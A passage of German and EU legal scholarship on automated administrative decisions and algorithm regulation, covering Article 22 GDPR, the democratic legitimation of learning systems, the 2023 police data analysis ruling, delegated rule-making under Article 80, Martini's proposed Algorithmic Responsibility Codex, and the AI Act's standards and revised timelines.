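Read as a prohibition, the dignity argument would rule out too much. Neither a statute nor a contract can justify a violation of dignity, yet Article 22 accepts both, as well as consent, as grounds for a fully automated decision. If such decisions violated dignity as such, those exceptions would be unconstitutional by German standards, and so would every automatic tax notice. Martini does not go that far. He calls the idea a guiding thought behind the rule, but an authority cannot tell from a guiding thought which decisions it may automate.

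Steinbach (2021), in *Regulierung algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungen*, denies that Article 22's closeness to the object formula helps to interpret it at all. The book traces the rule to the French data protection act of 1978. A French commission had warned in 1975 that leaving the assessment of human situations entirely to computers would be an abdication. The French debate drew on civil liberties, respect for private life and the free development of the personality. German lawyers later based their own justification on dignity.

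Steinbach also separates two things that German authors mean when they call someone the object of an automated decision. One is that people lose control because they cannot understand the process. The other is that they face something without empathy. A good explanation can address the first complaint but not the second. Steinbach looks for a firmer basis in informational self-determination, which should also cover how a decision comes about, and in the bans on discrimination. Martini relies on both rights too, so he could drop the object formula and keep most of his proposals.

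In *Das Recht auf menschliche Entscheidung*, Mund (2022) takes the opposite position and derives a right to a human decision from the Basic Law. Mund draws on the authority's duties to obey the law and investigate the facts, and on the right to a fair procedure. On this view, a program follows a flow chart that humans have prepared rather than interpreting a statute in the ordinary sense. A learning system that imitates earlier cases may decide without regard to the statute that binds the authority.

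The right is less absolute than its name suggests. Mund welcomes automation in principle because it can make administration more efficient and more equal, and accepts that software may make some decisions alone. Others should be made by a human with guidance or help from software, and still others by humans alone. In most cases, either an official must decide or a human must review the automated result if the system refers it or the person affected asks for a review. The possibility of later review by a judge is enough in only a few cases.

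Mund's version therefore resembles the rights that Article 22 of the GDPR already gives people in cases of contract and consent, but it has a constitutional basis and applies more widely. A right to human review on request is easier to defend than a ban, since taxpayers who are satisfied with an automated notice can still get it quickly. Deriving that right from the constitution is harder to justify, because the duties to obey the law and to investigate the facts require a correct result and a careful procedure, and a good program might achieve both. Bremen's constitution, which Mund discusses as an earlier attempt at protection, is more explicit than the Basic Law and puts human beings above technology and machines, but it applies only in Bremen.

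Other lawyers consider even the existing limits excessive. Stegmüller, whose 2018 article Ludwigs and Velling discuss, calls the need for special permission formalistic and the exclusion of discretionary decisions a "massive brake" on electronic government. He also objects that a correct decision should not become open to challenge just because a machine issued it without permission. The cure allowed in the broadcasting fee case partly resolves this objection. His criticism is strongest for simple mass procedures, where delay and inconsistent treatment by clerks also harm people. It is weaker for discretionary decisions, because a faster decision does not help someone who needs a court to review the reasoning.

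### Who answers for a learning system?

The chain of legitimation from the people to a state decision runs mainly through the appointment of officials and through the statutes and ministerial instructions that bind them. The Constitutional Court asks whether the two together give the decision enough democratic legitimation.

A conventional program can fit this scheme well. Parliament sets the tax rate, the ministry approves the calculation, programmers write it into the software, and an official remains responsible for its use. If the minister wants a different lawful calculation, programmers can change the code. The program may also follow the statute more faithfully than human clerks would.

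The second route becomes weak with a learning system, because the system's decision rule comes from training data. Parliament did not enact the weights, and the minister did not approve them one by one. If the data consist of old decisions, the system may continue a practice that a new government wants to end. The minister can still have the system switched off or retrained, but cannot easily order a specific change in how it treats one factor. Ludwigs and Velling note that section 35a has settled only whether a machine can issue an administrative act. The problem of democratic legitimation persists, they write, and they expect learning systems to make it worse.

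The Constitutional Court came closest to this problem in its 2009 judgment on voting computers. It held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting without special technical knowledge, and found the use of voting computers in the 2005 federal election unconstitutional. But the court had a particular reason to be strict, because every chain of legitimation begins with an election. Citizens do not all need to understand a tax program if courts, auditors and parliament can have it examined.

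An official who signs the output restores the first route, because a properly appointed person has made the decision. Whether the signature achieves more depends on whether the official can realistically decide otherwise. Steinbach considers the formal distinction between automated and assisted decisions unsuitable, partly because people stick close to the first figure they see and trust automated systems too much. In Poland, where software sorted unemployed people into three groups from 2014, counsellors changed fewer than one in a hundred results, according to the digital rights group Panoptykon. A formal power to disagree may therefore change very little, although the figure alone does not prove blind obedience, since the software might usually have been right.

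The signature counts only if the official has the relevant facts, enough time and the power to depart from the recommendation. The EU's AI Act similarly requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to have the necessary competence, training and authority. Since the Schufa judgment, data protection law may also require a public authority to have legal permission for automated decisions if its officials almost always adopt a program's recommendation.

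### The 2023 judgment on police data analysis

On 16 February 2023 the Constitutional Court ruled on two state laws that let the police search and combine their databases automatically (1 BvR 1547/19, 1 BvR 2634/20). Hesse was already using such a system, built on software from the American company Palantir. Hamburg had a law allowing one but was not using it. The software links records that the police collected for separate purposes and can reveal connections between people, places and events. An officer still decides whether to act, so neither section 35a nor a ban on fully automated decisions would solve the problem.

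The court held that the analysis interferes with informational self-determination separately from the original collection of the data. It can produce new knowledge about a person, including someone who was only a witness or had reported a crime. The seriousness of the interference depends on the type and amount of data used and the methods the law permits. If the law sets few limits on these, the police may use the analysis only to protect particularly important interests, and only when facts point to a sufficiently specific danger.

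Both laws failed this test. They set no adequate threshold for using analysis to prevent future crimes, and they placed almost no limits on data or method. The court declared the Hamburg provision void. It let Hesse keep using its provision under restrictions until the end of September 2023, so that the state could pass a new law.

The judges, who were reviewing what the laws allowed and not only what the police were doing, also addressed learning systems. Such systems can develop their own patterns and use them to make predictions about people. Their results may become so hard to trace that the state loses control over them, and the systems may also discriminate. The police may therefore use them only with special procedural safeguards that make up for the limited traceability. This requirement is very close to Martini's case for validation and logging, but the court left the choice of safeguards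 to the legislature.

In June 2022 the EU's Court of Justice had gone further in a case about airline passenger data (C-817/19). The directive on such data requires authorities to screen passengers against criteria fixed in advance, so the court concluded that they may not use learning systems that change those criteria without human intervention or review. It added that the opacity of such systems might prevent passengers from finding out why the program had flagged them, which would endanger their right to an effective remedy in court. The ruling interprets one directive and does not ban learning systems in general.

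Hesse rewrote its law before the deadline. Bavaria introduced a similar power in 2024. The Society for Civil Rights (Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte), which had supported the earlier complaints, challenged it before the Constitutional Court in July 2025. Baden-Württemberg's parliament nevertheless approved its own legal basis that November. The legislatures have kept the technology and tried to meet the court's conditions by statute.

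## Who may write the detailed rules for algorithms?

Amending a statute takes months at best, while a company can change its software in a week. Martini recognises that this is a problem for his own proposals. He wants operators to have more duties the more sensitive their application is for fundamental rights, so somebody has to classify applications, including new ones as they appear. Parliament cannot foresee them all, and a very tightly worded statute leaves no room for unusual cases. He quotes the constitutional lawyer Georg Jellinek, who in 1887 thought it almost impossible to direct the life of a state by statute in advance and without exception.

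Parliament might require operators of highly sensitive software to keep logs and undergo an external audit. If a company then launches a program that ranks applicants for flats by analysing their messages to the landlord, someone has to decide whether those duties apply, preferably before the program is widely used.

### What Article 80 allows

Under Article 80 of the Basic Law, parliament may empower the federal government, a federal minister or the state governments to issue regulations, which bind citizens much as a statute does. The empowering statute must specify the content, purpose and extent of this power.

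Martini takes pollution law as his model for software. There, a government regulation lists every type of plant that needs a permit. Parliament could likewise set the risk classes, the criteria and the duties, and let the government list the applications. The government could then add the tenant-ranking program without waiting for parliament. It could also grant exemptions, as it can in genetic engineering law for products with unavoidable traces of modified organisms below a threshold. Such regulations can be very detailed. The one on waste water has 57 annexes, on subjects ranging from household sewage to wool washing.

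A statute that merely told the government to regulate "dangerous software" would not be enough, because it would leave the extent of the government's power open. The essential-matters doctrine also requires parliament to settle the main restrictions on companies' rights itself. Martini suggests that an authority could score each application for the possible damage and its probability, combine the scores, and compare the result with thresholds set by parliament. Operators could also classify their own software, facing stricter liability and penalties if they got it wrong. But he accepts this only for foreseeable risks below a critical level and warns that it would create considerable legal uncertainty.

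Martini considers it unconstitutional for parliament to bypass the ministry and let a commission of engineers and ethicists decide what goes on the list, however good the experts are. He reads Article 80 as an exhaustive account of how parliament may delegate rule-making. If even the government, which answers to parliament, may make rules only under strict conditions, parliament certainly cannot give that power to private people. Article 80 lets the recipient pass the power on if the statute permits it, but only to state bodies within the chain of legitimation. Voters could not remove a private commission for leaving the tenant-ranking program off the list, as they can a government.

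Parliament could also refer to a list drawn up by DIN, the German standards institute, which is a private association. Martini considers a static reference to the 2026 edition lawful, because members of parliament can read that edition and adopt it as their own. He considers a dynamic reference to the edition "in force at the time" unlawful, because DIN could add the program in 2028 and change the law without a vote in parliament. With a static reference, however, the list becomes outdated as quickly as a statute would, which is the problem Martini set out to solve. In a footnote, he questions whether a mainly technical body can translate legal requirements into suitable exceptions.

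A commission that only advises avoids these objections, since its proposals bind nobody. The state must still set the commission's decision procedure, make the process transparent and keep control of the final rule. These requirements become stricter the more the proposals determine the outcome. One of Martini's examples is the Minimum Wage Commission, in which employers and unions propose the level of the minimum wage. It is closer to the limit of what an advisory body may do than he suggests, because the government can adopt or reject the proposal but cannot change it. Parliament can still overrule the commission by statute, as it did in 2022 when it raised the minimum wage to twelve euros.

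A government regulation prepared with expert advice is therefore the best way to set the list of risky software. The government can update it to keep pace with the technology, and a minister remains answerable for it.

### Does the Constitutional Court bar dynamic references?

Martini's ban on dynamic references is more categorical than the case law. *Verfassungswidrigkeit der Blankettstrafvorschrift des Rindfleischetikettierungsgesetzes* (BVerfG, 2016) concerned a Berlin kebab manufacturer whom a local court had fined 25,000 euros for leaving 60 kilograms of beef unlabelled and mislabelling another 106 kilograms. The Beef Labelling Act made breaches of EU labelling rules punishable by up to a year in prison, but left a ministry to specify which breaches were crimes. The Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) declared the offence void because parliament had to make that decision itself.

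The court also considers static references unobjectionable. A dynamic reference can mean that a legislature no longer determines the content of its own law, but the court permits such references within the limits of the rule of law, democracy and federalism. Fundamental rights can narrow those limits further. In *Verfassungsmäßigkeit einer Strafnorm des Lebensmittel-, Bedarfsgegenstände- und Futtermittelgesetzbuchs* (BVerfG, 2020), the court upheld a food-law offence that also works by referring to regulations and EU law.

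Neither decision settles the question for DIN standards, since both concerned criminal law and references to EU law, which public institutions make. A 1983 decision about benefits for former miners is more relevant. The court held that the legislature may not subject citizens entirely to rules that unions and employers agree between themselves, because those citizens have given the two sides no mandate. But it made an exception where the content of the rules is essentially settled. In February 2016 it objected to a state law that left the main decisions about accrediting degree courses largely to other bodies, including private agencies.

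Martini is therefore probably right about the list of risky software, but his rule is too broad. The list determines who bears heavy duties, and nobody can settle its content in advance. A dynamic reference to a standard for log file formats would be easier to defend, because parliament would already have decided who must keep logs and what they must contain.

### The Algorithmic Responsibility Codex

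There is a good case for involving companies in writing the rules. In the 2017 article, Martini argues that providers know the risks of their systems best and most likely know how to reduce them, whereas the state has limited capacity to inspect. Companies are also more willing to follow rules if they took part early on.

He has little faith in voluntary promises, though, which companies often make for show. His example is the European Commission's attempt to get Facebook to deal properly with racist posts through self-regulation. In the opinion he adds that many codes have been vague, lacked sanctions and largely repeated existing law. He cites an experiment by McNamara, Smith and colleagues (2018), in which showing software developers a professional code of ethics did not measurably change their decisions.

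Martini therefore proposes an "Algorithmic Responsibility Codex", modelled on German company law. Listed companies must declare every year whether they follow the recommendations of the Corporate Governance Code and explain any departures. A commission with members from consumer associations, civil society, software companies, public administration and academia would write the recommendations for software. Under Martini's draft clause, providers of sensitive applications would make a similar declaration and keep it permanently on their websites. The authority could fine them if the declaration proved false.

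If the code recommended testing credit scores for indirect discrimination twice a year, an agency that tested only once would break no law, provided it admitted this and explained why. If it falsely claimed to test twice, it would risk a fine and, Martini hopes, damage to its reputation with consumers.

This last kind of pressure is weakest where Martini needs it most. A shareholder who dislikes a company's explanation can sell the shares, but a person with a poor credit score cannot switch to another credit agency, because the landlord chooses which one to use. For gatekeepers like credit agencies, the Codex can supplement binding duties but hardly replace them.

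The Codex is also hard to reconcile with Martini's objection to dynamic references, since the duty to declare would extend to each new edition. He would have to argue that the recommendations themselves are not binding, and that parliament enacts the only binding duty, which is to declare and explain. As a further safeguard, company law limits this duty to recommendations that the justice ministry has officially published. The argument becomes less convincing as recommendations become harder to depart from in practice.

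### Little room for national rules

Germany could not introduce the Codex alone, Martini explains, because the GDPR prescribes the permitted forms of self-regulation and "comply or explain" is not among them. He does not regret this limit. If Germany alone tightened its rules, he argues, digital companies would tend to settle in member states with laxer ones, and consumers would find it harder to enforce high standards. His 2017 article called for a common European strategy. In the opinion, he leaves Germany mainly the rules on discrimination, liability and legal action, and the approval of products such as medical software and care robots. Later rulings support him on legal action. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that the GDPR does not prevent national law from letting consumer associations sue over data protection breaches, and in 2024 it held the same for competitors.

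The EU's counterpart to Article 80 is Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, under which the legislature may let the Commission supplement or amend non-essential parts of a law through delegated acts. Martini recommends using these acts, together with guidelines, to develop a system of risk thresholds. He draws too sharp a contrast between German law, where what is essential depends on fundamental rights, and EU law, where it depends on the basic direction of policy. In 2012 the Court of Justice annulled EU rules on surveillance at sea borders partly because they allowed such serious interference with fundamental rights that the legislature itself had to decide.

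### Basic Law or EU Charter?

Whether a German court applies the Basic Law or the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights depends on how much discretion EU law leaves the member states. The Constitutional Court explained when each applies in two decisions of 6 November 2019.

In *Right to be forgotten I* (1 BvR 16/13), a man convicted of murder in 1982 objected that searches for his name led to old reports in the magazine *Der Spiegel*'s online archive. EU data protection law lets each member state decide how to balance privacy and the press. The court therefore applied the Basic Law, presuming that the Basic Law's protection normally satisfies the Charter as well, and upheld the man's complaint.

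In *Right to be forgotten II* (1 BvR 276/17), a businesswoman wanted Google to stop listing a television report that criticised her treatment of an employee. EU law was fully uniform here, so the court reviewed the case against the Charter, which it had not previously done in such cases, and she lost. The court would still apply the Basic Law if the EU's protection of fundamental rights became generally inadequate.

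A dispute about how a credit agency processes data under the GDPR therefore mainly falls under the Charter, while state laws on police data analysis fall under the Basic Law where EU law leaves room for them. Article 80 has an even narrower scope, covering only regulations made under German statutes. When the EU delegates rule-making, Martini can still argue that binding rules need democratic legitimation, but he can't rely on Article 80, from which he derives that argument.

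### Private standards under the AI Act

The AI Act comes close to Martini's preferred solution for the list. The European Parliament and the Council adopted an annex of high-risk uses, which includes recruitment and credit scoring. The Commission may add uses by delegated act only if they fall within the annex's existing areas and are at least as risky as the uses already listed, and Parliament or the Council can block the change. The Commission could plausibly add the tenant-ranking program, because the annex covers access to essential services and the Act's recitals include housing among them.

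Private bodies have more influence over what the duties mean in practice. A high-risk system needs suitable training data, logs, human oversight and appropriate accuracy, but the Act does not specify how accurate a credit score has to be. The Commission has asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, which are private associations, to work out such details. It assesses each finished standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, the law presumes that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers.

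Formally, this arrangement largely meets Martini's criteria for German law. The presumption applies to a particular edition of a standard, and a revised edition counts only after the Commission publishes a reference to it. Providers may also comply in other ways, and the Commission can adopt its own specifications if suitable standards are missing. But a provider who ignores the standard has to demonstrate compliance without the presumption, so most providers will probably follow the standard.

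The committees also have to make choices that are not purely technical. To write a test for bias, they must choose a measure of error, as the dispute over Compas showed. Martini is right to doubt technical bodies on this point. The Court of Justice has at least treated harmonised standards as part of EU law since 2016, and in 2024 it recognised an overriding public interest in access to them.

The EU postponed the Act's high-risk rules, which were due to start on 2 August 2026, partly so that companies would first have the necessary standards and guidelines, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The amending regulation, (EU) 2026/1744, was published on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, as the law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The rules will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to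 systems built into products from 2 August 2028, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

The Commission had wanted the start to depend on when the standards were ready. That would have given private committees considerable power over when a public law took effect. The legislature chose fixed dates instead, which will apply even if the standards are late, as the law firm Paul, Weiss points out in *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

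Germany was also late in naming its supervisory authorities, which member states had to do by 2 August 2025, according to the government's bill, published by the Deutscher Bundestag. The resulting act, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), dates from 22 July 2026. It took effect a week later and gave the central role to the Federal Network Agency, as the agency announced that day (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). The agency supervises AI in sensitive areas such as education and the management of workers, and receives complaints. The financial regulator BaFin and the states' media authorities remain responsible for their own sectors.

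In the opinion, Martini advised against a separate authority for algorithms because the subject spans data protection, discrimination and competition law. He wanted a support unit to supply the existing authorities with expertise. The Bundesnetzagentur's new Coordination and Competence Centre, which helps the other authorities with difficult decisions, is close to that idea. The agency also enforces the law, so it has more power than Martini's support unit would have needed. It can already act against prohibited AI practices, but the high-risk rules for recruitment software and credit scoring will not apply until December 2027.
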